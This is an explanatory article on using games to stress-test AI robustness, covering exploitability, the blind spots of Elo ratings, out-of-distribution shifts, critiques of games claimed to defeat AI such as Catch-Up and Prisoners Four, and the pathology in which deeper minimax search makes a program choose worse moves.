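# Games as Stress Tests of AI Robustness

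## What a game can test, and what an average score hides

A game-based stress test uses a game, or an altered version of one, to find the conditions under which an AI player fails, by searching for the opponent, position or rule change that most harms its performance. Ordinary evaluations measure how well a system usually plays, using the share of games it wins or its place in a league table. Stress tests examine *robustness*, which means continuing to perform well when opponents, situations or rules differ from those the system met in training. Researchers have applied such tests both to specialist programs that play one game better than any human and to general-purpose language models that play many games with mixed success.

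Games are among the oldest test-beds in AI. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts its account of game-playing programs with the chess and checkers programs of the 1950s, and games appeal to researchers for much the same reasons today. A game has fixed rules, so other researchers can pose exactly the same problem years later. It has an exact score, so nobody needs to judge how good a result is. A computer can also reset the game and play it again thousands of times. *Games for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds that games allow what-if experiments that would be hard to run safely in the real world.

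Many people also play games and have public ratings, so a model's play can be compared with theirs. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran their chess model on the public server Lichess and reported that it played very fast chess better than 48.5% of the players there. Sometimes the human comparison uses far fewer people. Luo and colleagues review GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in browser games, whose "novice" and "expert" reference scores each come from one person.

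Games are also useful for testing language models. A fixed list of questions stops being a good test once models can answer nearly all of it or the answers leak into training data, but a game against a new opponent is a new problem. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) ranked 39 language models on ten games, from chess to poker and bargaining, for Google DeepMind and its data-science platform Kaggle. The ranking took 147,015 matches and about $1.4 million in model fees, so repeating games many times can be expensive.

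### From win rates to the worst opponent

A player's *policy* is its complete rule for choosing moves, including any random choices. The simplest measure of a policy is its win rate, the share of games it wins against some set of opponents, usually with a draw counting as half a win. A win rate means little without knowing who the opponents were, and the Elo rating, which chess organisations use for human players, is an attempt to correct for that. Each player gets a number R, and the formula for the expected score of player 1 against player 2 is

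1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of one half, and a lead of 400 points gives ten elevenths, about 91%. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. In the ranking by Plomecka and colleagues, the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is rated 424 and the bottom one, GPT-6 Luna, is rated 78, so the formula predicts that Carbon takes about 88% of the points in their games.

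Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 to every player's rating changes no prediction, so a rating alone does not show how far a player is from perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) avoids this problem on small boards of the game Hex by using a program that plays perfectly as the zero of the scale, but almost no game of interest has such a program.

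Win rates and Elo ratings both describe *average-case* performance: the expected result over ordinary opponents or situations. *Worst-case* performance is the result against the most damaging ones. To make the second idea exact, write u(π, σ) for the average score of policy π against an opponent with policy σ. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play on both sides gives a fixed average score v, the value of the game. The *exploitability* of π is then

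e(π) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ).

The opponent's policy that attains this minimum is called the *best response* to π, because it scores highest against π. Exploitability is how much more the best response scores against π than perfect play would allow. A policy with zero exploitability scores at least v on average against any opponent. For a program that must play both seats, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the shortfalls from the two seats.

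### A worked example

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores one point, a loss minus one and a draw zero. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero, and a player who picks each move a third of the time, at random, is guaranteed that value on average. Another player might choose rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each.

| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
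| Uniform random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Always rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |

The bias towards rock doesn't lower the player's average score against a random opponent, but the player loses an average of a quarter of a point per game against an opponent who always plays paper. Always playing paper is the best response, since mixing moves only averages the last three rows of the table. The player's exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

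Elo ratings would not show this. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that, once Elo ratings settle, they reproduce only each player's total expected score, not which opponents the points came from. In a pool with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors specialists, the rock-heavy player and the uniform random player, whom nobody can exploit, both average exactly one half and so receive the same rating. If the pool has twice as many scissors specialists, the exploitable player receives the higher rating.

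Suppose instead that the pool consists of 99 random players and one paper specialist. The specialist changes the rock-heavy player's rating by less than one Elo point, while the margin of error in the ranking by Plomecka and colleagues spans about fourteen points for a typical model. An evaluator could find the flaw in the records of individual matches, but only if the pool included a paper specialist and the evaluator knew which match to look at.

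Rock, paper and scissors beat each other in a circle, which no single scale of strength can express. Real programs can do the same. Balduzzi and colleagues examined two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings picked the wrong favourite in two of those three pairings. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess model of that name, reports a rating of 1890 from games against the engine Stockfish, below two rivals at 2001 and 2021. But in direct matches against those rivals, the model took 57.5% and 56.1% of the points. Plomecka and colleagues list the assumption of a single underlying strength among the limitations of their table.

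Some current language models, like the rock-heavy player, choose predictably. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play matching pennies, in which two players each pick one of two actions, and one wants the choices to match while the other wants them to differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses. In one version of the game, where the right policy is an even split, the model Gemma 4 picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, the model's overall split was exactly even, but an opponent who noticed the pattern could have won every round.

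Foster also measured how much an informed opponent could gain from such patterns, using half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best fixed action and the other half to measure what that action earned. Even when the models had a random-number tool, the opponent gained about 4 to 14% over its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, while its gain against the other two was indistinguishable from zero. These gains are modest, but many users run copies of the same model, so an opponent could learn a pattern from one copy and use it against the next.

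A match against an excellent opponent can understate a program's weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained a standard learning program on Leduc, a miniature form of poker, and tested it against an opponent computed to play almost perfectly. The program lost 0.72 a game. Its exploitability, which measures losses to a best response designed around its mistakes, was 2.39 a game, slightly worse than a random player's. The near-perfect opponent won less because it protects its own score and leaves many of the other side's mistakes unexploited. Weak opponents can also mislead. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fixed opponents can reward a brittle program for exploiting their particular flaws, even though the program is itself exploitable.

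Exploitability can rate programs of very different strength as equally bad, as Timbers and colleagues acknowledge. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how hard the weakness is to find, for instance by how much training an attacker needs. In large games, exploitability can't be computed exactly in practice, because finding a best response requires a pass through the whole game, and two-player no-limit poker has around 10^160 decision points. Researchers instead train an *adversary* against a fixed *victim* and report how much it wins. This result is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attack may exist even when the trained one fails.

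### Five ways to leave the training distribution

A specially trained opponent is one way to put a system in situations unlike those it was trained on, which are called *out-of-distribution*. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sorts the possible differences between training and test into four types: the starting state, the observations, the dynamics (how the world responds to an action) and the reward. In games, these are unusual positions, changed appearance, changed rules and changed goals. Games with more than one player add unfamiliar opponents.

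Chess provides a clear example of testing a model on *unusual positions*. Mészáros and colleagues trained their model on about 528 million positions after removing about 2.5 million that can only arise when a pawn is promoted, such as boards with three white queens. On ordinary test positions, the model always chose a legal move and agreed with Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. On positions with surplus pieces, 97% of its moves were still legal, but agreement fell to 30%. On artificial boards with up to fifteen knights, 90% of its moves were legal and 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. Agreement with an engine is a rough measure, because positions differ in how many good moves they offer. Even so, the model's ability to make legal moves declined far less than its ability to choose good ones.

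A change of *appearance*, such as new colours, a shifted camera or different names for the same objects, alters what the player sees but not the game itself, so it should make no difference. But in Foster's experiment, when the model Qwen3.8 answered without reasoning first, it chose an action 29 percentage points less often if the action was labelled J rather than F.

*Changed rules* alter what actions do or which ones are allowed, as in the often-used alternative modes of old Atari video games. *Changed goals* alter what counts as success, but it is hard to change the goal alone. The chess variant Horde also changes the starting position: White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The model of Mészáros and colleagues, middling at ordinary chess, was better than only 8.4% of Lichess players at Horde. In a tournament against weakened engines, it won 76 of 250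 games as Black, with the new goal, and 31 of 250 as White, which still wins by checkmate but plays with the unfamiliar pieces. Black has a slight advantage in Horde, but the gap suggests that the unfamiliar position did more harm than the unfamiliar goal.

*Unfamiliar opponents* change the style of play but keep the same board, rules and aim. A program that learns by playing against itself has practised only against styles that its own training produced, so it may never have needed to answer a style that a competent version of itself would not adopt. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary that learned to exploit an AlphaZero-type program, which learns this way, and later attacks on Go programs have followed the same idea.

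Researchers have tested some of these shifts more than others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* catalogues 55 test environments, of which 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. None varies only the reward. The survey's explanation is that it is easier to rearrange or recolour objects than to build a simulator whose dynamics can change. Published evidence of robustness may therefore lean towards the shifts that are easiest to produce.

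### Understanding and shortcuts

Shifts matter because a score on the training game cannot show what a system has learned. Suppose the exit is in the north wall of every training maze. One program learns to look for exits, and another learns to head north. The second has learned a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts success in training but is not the goal of the task. If both programs make the same moves in every training maze, they will score the same there no matter how often the evaluator repeats the test, so the evaluator needs a maze with its exit elsewhere to tell them apart.

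The usual measure of this problem is the generalisation gap, the average score on the training instances minus the average score on the test instances. If the two sets are identical, the gap is zero by definition, both for the program that seeks exits and for the one that goes north. The survey also notes that a policy that moves at random is likely to have a gap of zero, so the gap is of little use without the test score. Procgen, a suite of computer-generated arcade games, uses a common design in which a program trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

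Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a language model's training set contained, and it may well include rulebooks, walkthroughs and records of other people's games. Luo and colleagues describe one way to test for this. The benchmark SpireBench consistently renames every term in the card game *Slay the Spire*, and the results show that the models' performance depends partly on what they already knew about the game. A lower score on an altered game is still only a clue, since the altered game may simply be harder. Every altered game therefore raises the problem of what psychologists call *construct validity*, which is whether a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

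A stronger precaution is to use a *held-out game*, one kept from developers and out of the training data until the test. Luo and colleagues advise care in identifying what is new. A new level usually keeps the old rules and controls, a new mode may change either, and a game with a new title may still reward familiar navigation habits.

A game score measures the whole configured system, not the model alone. That system includes a *harness*, the software that passes the model its observations of the game, carries its memory and sends its moves. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.82 out of 100 with the standard harness and 99.95 with another that handled its reasoning and conversation history differently. Anyone who compares two models, or one model before and after a rule change, has to use the same harness for both.

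### Three meanings of "chaos"

People who propose games to confound AI often say that the game should be chaotic, and the word covers three different properties.

*Randomness* is chance within the game, such as a shuffled deck or a roll of the dice. It mainly makes test results noisier. The rock-heavy player loses 0.25 points a game on average to the paper specialist, but single results range from −1 to +1, and the expected loss reaches twice the statistical error only after about 44 games. Evaluators can remove some of this noise. For example, Plomecka and colleagues can replay a match with the same random seed and the seats swapped, so that each model gets the other's luck.

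Games without chance can still be chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning sensitive to small changes. In chess, for example, shifting one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one. A system that judges positions by their resemblance to earlier ones is vulnerable to this, because two nearly identical positions can require opposite moves. A system that calculates ahead is less vulnerable, but only up to the depth at which it stops calculating.

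The third kind is *rules that overturn a position*, such as a card that makes the players exchange hands or a rule that every piece changes sides on the twentieth move. Such a rule can wipe out an advantage that a player spent the whole game building. It doesn't have to involve chance, and a player who knows about the change on move twenty can prepare for it, perhaps by aiming for the losing position on move nineteen. If the rule takes effect at a random moment without warning, players can prepare much less, and the outcome depends more on luck.

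## Games designed to defeat planning and pattern recognition

Some designers have built games around rules that overturn a position. They argue that if players can move each other's pieces, an AI has nothing to plan towards and no patterns to learn. In *A game that stymies AI*, Steven Brams (2022) similarly argues that a learning program cannot master the number game Catch-Up against an opponent who moves at random. None of these games uses dice or hidden cards, so any difficulty must come from the rules or the opponent.

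### The rules

*Controlled Chaos Chess* follows the ordinary rules of chess until a player captures a piece. That player must then move one of the opponent's other pieces, except the king, to an empty square on the opponent's first two ranks. The opponent then does the same, and normal play resumes until the next capture. A relocated piece may not capture, give check or threaten another piece. A capture that gives check or checkmate triggers no relocations. According to the designer, each capture wrecks the formations on the board, so every advantage is temporary and having extra pieces mostly gives the opponent more targets.

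McCormack's *Superposition Checkers* adds the same rule to checkers, except that a relocated piece can go to any empty square. McCormack presents the game as the simplest of more than a hundred meant to expose blind spots in AI.

*Prisoners Four* builds on Score Four, in which players stack pieces in a 4×4×4 cube and try to make lines of four. On each turn, a player can place a new piece on a stack, move any piece of either colour to the top of a stack, or take an enemy piece prisoner from anywhere in the cube. Each player can take up to four prisoners, which never return to play. The game ends when one player has no pieces left to play. The player with more lines of four wins, and the number of prisoners breaks a tie. The designer challenges sceptics to name one strategy that works when the opponent can undo it on the next turn.

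*Butterfly Wings 4* is played in a 6×6×6 grid, and the first line of four wins. When a player has three in a row, the opponent may permanently remove one of their own pieces, even from the bottom of a stack, and then move up to two pieces from the tops of stacks. HackerNoon's *Structural Evaluation Collapse in Deterministic Games* presents the game as a "constructive proof" that AI cannot play some deterministic games meaningfully, however much computing power it has. The designer, who uses the name Vitae A. Reignee, claims that even records of eight million human games would be useless for training.

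These designers offer arguments but no experiments. The designer of Controlled Chaos Chess recalls that AI struggled more and more as the rules developed, but gives no programs, games or scores. The supposed proof for Butterfly Wings 4 is a list of things an AI needs, such as a way to evaluate positions, and an assertion that the rules take them away. McCormack admits to having no proof and says the argument may contain a basic oversight.

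These games have drawn little public discussion. The *Chess* list of posts on the forum LessWrong dates *Superposition Checkers* to about April 2025, and the forum labelled it "Insufficient Quality for AI Content". On DEV Community, a site for programmers, neither McCormack's post nor Reignee's *The First Provable AI-Proof Game* drew any comments.

### Is there nothing to plan for?

Planning is useless against every opponent only if every legal move in every position leads to the same result. The standard way to check this is *backward induction*, which works out the best moves by starting from the end of the game. It labels every finished position with its result, then gives each position one move from the end the best result that the player to move can reach. It repeats this for earlier positions until it reaches the starting position. In a finite game without chance or hidden information,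 every position then has a definite value: a win for one side, a win for the other, or a draw.

Simple backward induction works only when a game can't return to an earlier position. In Controlled Chaos Chess, the players can shuffle their rooks back and forth, and in Prisoners Four one player can keep moving a piece that the other keeps moving back. *Retrograde analysis* handles these loops. A program lists every position and labels the finished ones. It then labels a position as won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program repeats this step until it can add no more labels. The positions still unlabelled are draws, because neither player can force a win from them.

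Some endings in Controlled Chaos Chess can be won just as they are in ordinary chess. Suppose White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. The only possible capture is the black king taking the rook, which would leave nothing to relocate. The chaos rule therefore has no effect, and the usual method of forcing checkmate works. The same is true of a queen against a lone king. These wins are possible because captured pieces stay off the board and checkmate still ends the game. A player can aim for such an ending earlier in the game, so an extra rook is still worth having.

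The relocations also disrupt the game less than the designer suggests. After the first capture, the players relocate two of the 31 remaining pieces and the other 29 stay where they are. Players can plan around the rule by looking for captures that give check, which win a piece without disturbing anything else. Even the designer assumes that players will know how to avoid Fool's Mate, a checkmate that a careless White can suffer on Black's second move, although the game is supposed to make such patterns worthless.

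The rule makes looking ahead harder. After the first capture, the capturing player moves one of at most 14 pieces to one of at most 16 squares, and the opponent moves one of at most 15 pieces to one of at most 16 squares, which gives an upper limit of 53,760 combinations of relocations. The real number is much lower because many of those squares are occupied, but a program that tries every continuation will still search fewer moves ahead than in chess. Human players will also look fewer moves ahead, so the added difficulty does not show whether a human or a program would win.

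The Prisoners Four challenge also has an answer, because nobody can undo the last move of the game. Players only count lines at the end, so each wants to be ahead when the pieces run out. Placing a piece brings the end closer and moving one delays it, so players can plan the timing. A captured prisoner is a permanent gain, and there is a limit to how much one turn can undo. If a player has completed two lines that share no column, the opponent can break one next turn but not both.

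Reignee challenges researchers to design any AI that plays Butterfly Wings 4 better than random. A very simple program would succeed by completing a line of four whenever it can and otherwise moving at random. It would win immediately in positions where a random player would usually miss the chance, so its average result must be better. A stronger program could also learn when to avoid making three in a row. If the opponent already has two pieces in line, the right to reposition two more might let them complete the four, so it may be better to wait.

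### Catch-Up and the random opponent

Catch-Up is a better test of the argument because its designers have studied it extensively through calculation and simulation. Two players draw from a shared set of numbers, usually 1 to N. The first player takes one number. The players then alternate turns, starting with the second player, and on each turn a player takes numbers one at a time until their total equals or passes the opponent's. When the numbers run out, the player with the higher total wins.

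Isaksen et al. (2015) designed the game Catch-Up for people, and wanted scores to stay close so that experts and novices could enjoy playing each other. Neither player can lead by more than the largest number in the set. But even when the score is close, the player who is behind may already have a forced win.

Brams later argued that Catch-Up may be beyond the reach of AI because of how AI learns. A program can find patterns in the play of an opponent who follows a fixed rule, but an opponent who moves at random has none. The same move may win one game and lose the next, so Brams concludes that the program can't discover which moves are best. This would not matter in chess or Go, where a random player soon falls hopelessly behind, but in Catch-Up nobody falls far behind.

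The set {1, 2, 3} is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the second player chooses at random among the legal replies, a win is worth one point, and a draw is worth half a point.

| First player takes | Equally likely replies | Results for the first player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2; or 3 | Win 4–2; draw 3–3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3; or 1 then 3 | Draw 3–3; loss 2–4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 then 2; or 2 then 1 | Draw 3–3; draw 3–3 | 0.50 |

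A first player who plans will take the 1 and average 0.75, while one who opens at random will average 0.5. Although the second player's next choice is unpredictable, a program can learn the average result of each opening by keeping score. After sixteen games with each opening, the gap in average result between taking the 1 and taking the 3 would be about four times the statistical error.

With {1, 2, 3, 4}, a first player who takes the 2 and then plays as well as possible wins three quarters of the games against a random opponent and draws the rest, for an average score of 0.875. A first player who always moves at random averages about 0.52. With either set, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, worth 0.5, so the random second player's exploitability is 0.25 with three numbers and 0.375 with four.

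Brams compares Catch-Up with rock-paper-scissors, where random play also hinders an AI. In Brams's view, Catch-Up differs because it has a winning strategy, but randomness makes that strategy impossible to learn. However, random play in Catch-Up gives away points that an opponent can collect, which uniform random play in rock-paper-scissors does not.

Isaksen and colleagues solved the game for sets of up to 20 numbers. They used a form of backward induction that skips moves which cannot affect the result and stores positions it has already evaluated. Storing positions helps a great deal because many orders of play lead to the same position. A game with 18 numbers can unfold in about 6.4 quadrillion ways but has only about 4.6 million distinct positions.

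With 3 to 20 numbers, perfect play leads to a draw whenever the numbers add up to an even total. When the total is odd, the first player can force a win with 5, 6, 13 or 17 numbers, and the second player can force one with 9, 10, 14 or 18. A forced win works against any opponent, including one who moves at random.

Brams's evidence that random play is competitive comes from simulations with ten numbers. A random first player won 41.7% of games against a second player who always took the largest possible lead, 60.9% against one who kept the lead as small as possible, and 46.5% against one who used as many numbers as possible. Isaksen and colleagues chose these as simple strategies that beginners might try, and none of the players learned. A perfect second player would have won every game, because the second player can force a win with ten numbers.

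The results with the seats swapped also weaken Brams's argument. When the player who maximised the lead went first, it beat a random second player in 63% of games, compared with 50% for a random first player. The first player loses under perfect play, so even from the losing side, a crude rule can exploit a random opponent.

Later versions of the claim go further. In *A game that poses a challenge to artificial intelligence*, an article labelled as a commercial profile, Brams (2024) states that the group has "demonstrated" that AI struggles with Catch-Up against a random player. SciPod repeats this in a podcast script and cites the same three percentages. Those percentages come from simulations that compared fixed rules with one another and didn't include a learning system.

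Brams anticipates the objection that a computer could just use backward induction, and replies first that this would be following a human recipe, not artificial intelligence. That may be a reasonable use of the term, but the random player loses whether or not the program counts as AI. It also isn't clear why a program would have to learn from random opponents, since AlphaZero, Brams's own example of a successful learner, improves by playing against itself.

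The second part of the reply is stronger. Brams argues that no foreseeable computer could find the perfect strategy with 100 numbers. Rob Eastaway likewise compares the game with 50 numbers to chess, and notes that nobody knows which player it favours. But a program doesn't need to solve the whole game to beat a random opponent. It could move at random until about twenty numbers are left, then calculate the best replies to a random player. This can't lower its average result, and will raise it if any of the remaining choices matter. People can study endings too. Feng (2024), in *Analysis of All the End Game Possibilities in Catch-up*, works through those with three or four numbers left.

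Catch-Up could still be a useful robustness test of another kind. With ten numbers, a first player who keeps the lead small beats a second player who maximises it in 79.7% of games. With nine numbers, the same strategy wins only 34.1%. A program could easily learn to keep the lead small as a shortcut, and testing it on a set of a slightly different size would expose this. Isaksen and colleagues suggest random sets with missing or repeated numbers for a similar reason, to stop people memorising openings.

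### The designers' replies

The designer of Prisoners Four accepts that a finite, deterministic game has a solution in theory, but denies that this helps anyone to play it, comparing the solution to a memorised dictionary whose words keep changing their meanings. The designer is right that a perfect strategy can exist without players knowing how to find it. Nobody has solved chess either. However, programs beat people at chess without a solution, because partial calculation and rough estimates of a position are good enough. To show that Prisoners Four is different, the designer would have to show that these methods fail there. The dictionary comparison doesn't do this, since the rules of the game never change.

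Another reply is that humans can't plan in Prisoners Four either, according to its designer, but may notice sooner that planning is useless, while an AI goes on calculating. If planning is useless, noticing this would save time but couldn't improve anyone's score. If the people who notice do win more games, then some ways of playing are better than others and strategy is possible after all. The reply works only if an AI's calculations make its moves worse than random. Some kinds of lookahead can do this, but none of the designers has shown that it happens in their own game.

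Both McCormack and the designer of Prisoners Four also argue that nobody can reasonably ask for a mathematical proof that AI can't master the game, because such a proof would show AI how to master it. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample, since the proof that nobody can exploit a player who chooses uniformly at random doesn't give anyone a way to win.

The designer of Prisoners Four proposes an experiment. It would begin with a 3×3×3 version, "Prisoners Three", and an engine adapted from an existing program for three-dimensional Connect Four. An online platform would then let people play each other and the engine, give everyone an Elo-style rating and record the games. Researchers could look for common tactics and train an AI on the records. The plan would produce useful data, but it includes no player that moves at random, so it would be hard to tell whether anyone was playing well. The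 designer also says the engine is meant to demonstrate the limits of strategic methods, which assumes the result that the experiment should test.

The designer believes that the size of the cube hardly matters and that the 3×3×3 version is about as hard for AI as a 64×64×64 one, which makes the claim much easier to test. A column that holds up to three pieces of two colours can be in 15 different states, so nine columns give 15⁹, or about 38 billion, boards. Counting whose turn it is and up to four prisoners on each side gives at most 1.9 trillion positions, unless the full rules require players to keep track of something else. Discover's *How Human Brains Outwit Supercomputers* reports that researchers solved checkers in 2007 after cutting the number of positions to examine from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁴, about fifty times as many as in Prisoners Three. Retrograde analysis of Prisoners Three should therefore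 be feasible, and would show exactly where one move is better than another.

### What would refute the claim

According to HackerNoon's account of Butterfly Wings 4, any anomalies or inconsistencies in play "reinforce our conclusion" because nobody can calculate where they will occur. An AI's loss would support the conclusion, but so would a win, since it could be an anomaly. Because the conclusion fits every possible result, it can't be used to predict what will happen in the next game.

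Reignee's challenge to play better than random is much more useful, because a program could meet it. The designers would only have to agree on the test beforehand. For example, a fixed program could play 1,000 games against a random player, taking each seat half the time. If it won 55% of the games, with no draws, its lead would be more than three times the statistical error, and the claim would be false.

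The designers' predictions about ratings can also be tested. The designer of Controlled Chaos Chess expects players' Elo ratings to converge very quickly once everyone knows the opening traps, and McCormack expects ratings to collapse in Superposition Checkers. Researchers could enter several copies of one program in a league, each set to examine a different number of positions before moving. If the copies that examine more positions consistently finish higher, planning works in that game.

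They could also measure what the pieces are worth. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* examines the value of the pieces in self-play games of chess variants with altered rules. The same method would show whether a queen is still worth more than a pawn in Controlled Chaos Chess. The designer wonders whether even the advice to avoid losing your queen might fail there, but finds this hard to believe.

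If a program failed these tests, its failure would provide some support for the designers, but not for the claim that strategy is impossible. *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes research in which the training method behind AlphaGo failed on a category of games. The researchers' example was Nim, in which players take turns removing matchsticks. Mathematicians have known a simple rule for perfect play at Nim for more than a century, so a training method can fail even when an excellent strategy exists.

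This suggests that a better way to design a game against AI is to hide a pattern instead of trying to remove all of them. The forum post *A game designed to beat AI* recommends patterns that a person can work out by abstract reasoning but a program is unlikely to find by trial and error. Its example is the pigeonhole principle, which lets you see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit in 1,000 holes without trying every arrangement. The post also recommends long games, which make it harder for a learning program to tell which of its moves led to the result. If the pattern is too rigid, a programmer can simply write it into the program. Still, such a game could separate players who understand it from players who don't, while a game with no patterns would give everyone the same score.

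### Robotron and overload

Dave Plummer, a retired Microsoft engineer, is testing an AI on a game that makes planning difficult without changing its rules. In the 1982 arcade game *Robotron: 2084*, the player can move and shoot in eight directions while dozens of robots close in. Touching a robot is fatal. The player also tries to rescue humans scattered around the screen but can't save them all. PC Gamer's *A retired Microsoft engineer is training an AI to master Robotron* quotes Plummer calling the game one of the purest stress tests of real-time decision-making in commercial entertainment.

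Plummer had previously trained an AI to play *Tempest*, a 1981 arcade game in which the player moves along a single axis and the enemies are more predictable than in *Robotron*. *Robotron* requires many more decisions, and it runs at 60 frames a second, so a program that acts on every frame has about 17 milliseconds to choose each action. The designers of the board games claim that strategy is impossible, but Plummer doesn't make that claim about *Robotron*. The AI has to learn which dangers to avoid and which humans are worth the risk.

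Some of Robotron's difficulty depends on human weaknesses. Eugene Jarvis, one of its creators, told Plummer that the game exploits people's limited resources, for instance when they dodge a shot and run into a robot. An AI doesn't panic or get tired, so it avoids some of that pressure. It also trains on the same rules it is tested on. A high score would therefore show that it can make good decisions quickly in a crowded game, but not that it could cope with robots that moved in a new way. Plummer could test this by changing the robots' speed or behaviour after training.

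The project was still under way in March 2026. Plummer shows the training on a public dashboard, with live play and graphs of the AI's progress, so its failures are visible too.

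## When a disruptive rule tests skill and when it only adds noise

Around 1980, computer scientists discovered that looking further ahead can make a program choose worse moves. This happens only in some games, and researchers know a good deal about when. A game that defeats a program's planning is a good test only if its results also separate strong players from weak ones.

### How looking ahead can do harm

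A program that can't calculate to the end of a game often uses *minimax* search. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates who is winning in each position it reaches, and then applies backward induction as if those estimates were final results. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Dana Nau (1980) proved that for an infinite class of games, searching deeper leads to worse decisions, contrary to what programmers had long assumed.

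The reason is how errors combine. Suppose a program labels each position a win or a loss for White, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. It is White's turn, with two legal moves. The position is a win if either move leads to a win, so the program calls it a win if it has labeled either resulting position a win.

| White's two continuations | How the program misjudges the position | Error rate |
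|---|---|---|
| Both lose | It mistakes at least one for a win | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| One wins, one loses | It misses the win and labels the loss correctly | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Both win | It misses both wins | 0.1² = 1% |

Whether a deeper search helps depends on how often a player who can win has only one winning move, and how often both available moves win. If exactly one of the two moves always wins, a program that looks one move ahead, and guesses when both moves look the same, finds the winning move 90% of the time. This falls to 86% when the program looks two moves ahead, 77% at four moves and 67% at six, compared with 50% for guessing alone. If both moves always preserve a win, searching two moves ahead cuts the error rate in judging positions from 10% to 2% for lost positions and 3.6% for won ones.

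Nau's theorem covers games in which every position has the same number of moves, and every choice that matters has m good moves and n bad ones. For almost every pattern of independent errors, and all but finitely many values of m and n, the chance of choosing a good move approaches m/(m + n) as the search deepens, which is the success rate of a random choice. This happens because the moves become more and more likely to receive the same score, so the program has to pick among them at random. The theorem applies only while the search stops before the end of the game.

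Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, then found the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for a different purpose. The game starts with a board of squares, each randomly assigned a 1 (with about 38% probability) or a 0. One player throws away the left or right half of the board, the other throws away the top or bottom half of what remains, and so on until the last square decides the winner. Counting the 1s is a sensible way to estimate who is ahead, and it becomes much more accurate near the end, but searching deeper still led to worse choices. With fourteen moves left and only one of the two options winning, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 60.1% of the time, compared with 50.1% for a program that looked twelve moves ahead.

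### Why chess mostly escapes

In Pearl's game, the two halves of the board are unrelated, so a good position is no more likely than a bad one to have a good neighbour. In chess, a move changes only a small part of the board, and a player who is a queen ahead is still a queen ahead after most moves. To test whether this similarity between neighbouring positions matters, Nau kept the moves and scoring of Pearl's game but filled the board so that neighbouring positions had similar strengths. In this version, with fourteen moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% with a one-move search to 98.1% with a twelve-move search.

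The number of legal moves also affects whether deeper search helps. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) simulated games with five moves left and compared searching one move ahead with searching three. In Pearl's game, the deeper search raised the share of correct choices from 84.2% to 89.1% when there were two options a turn, but lowered it from 67.5% to 63.8% when there were six. In the version where neighbouring positions are similar, the deeper search raised the share in both cases.

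Chess is also protected because a game can end early. Nau reports Pearl's proof that, in a class of games without early endings, a program avoids the pathology only if each extra move of search cuts the error in its estimates by more than half. If some lines of play end early, the pathology disappears, because the program knows those results for certain. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran one program with two ways of estimating positions. The pathology appeared when the program recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, and vanished when it recognised them at several levels.

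Pearl also argued that minimax itself is flawed because it treats probabilities as facts. Suppose that after move A the opponent can choose between two positions, each with a 60% chance of being a win for the program. After move B, the chances are 50% and 90%. Minimax prefers A because A's worst case is better. But a move forces a win only if both of the opponent's replies lose. If the two positions are independent, multiplying their chances gives 36% for A and 45% for B. *Heuristic Search Theory* (Pearl, 1981) recommends this multiplication against a perfect opponent. But an opponent who shares the program's estimates would choose the 50% position after B, so minimax may still work well in practice. When Nau tested a multiplying rule on Pearl's game, it avoided the pathology but won only slightly more than half of 3,200 games against minimax.

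Looking further ahead can lead to worse decisions in some chess positions too. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) used simulations and real games to study this pathology, and found it in two chess endgames and a modified version of the board game kalah. They concluded that it is worst when players have many moves, neighbouring positions differ and the program's estimates take only a few distinct values.

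Rules that let players move each other's pieces add possible moves and probably make neighbouring positions less alike, so minimax could well become pathological in some of the proposed games. The risk seems higher in Prisoners Four, where players count their lines only at the end, than in Controlled Chaos Chess, where checkmate can come at any time. These games could still reward skill, as Pearl's game does, because one choice in Pearl's game is often a forced win and the other a forced loss.

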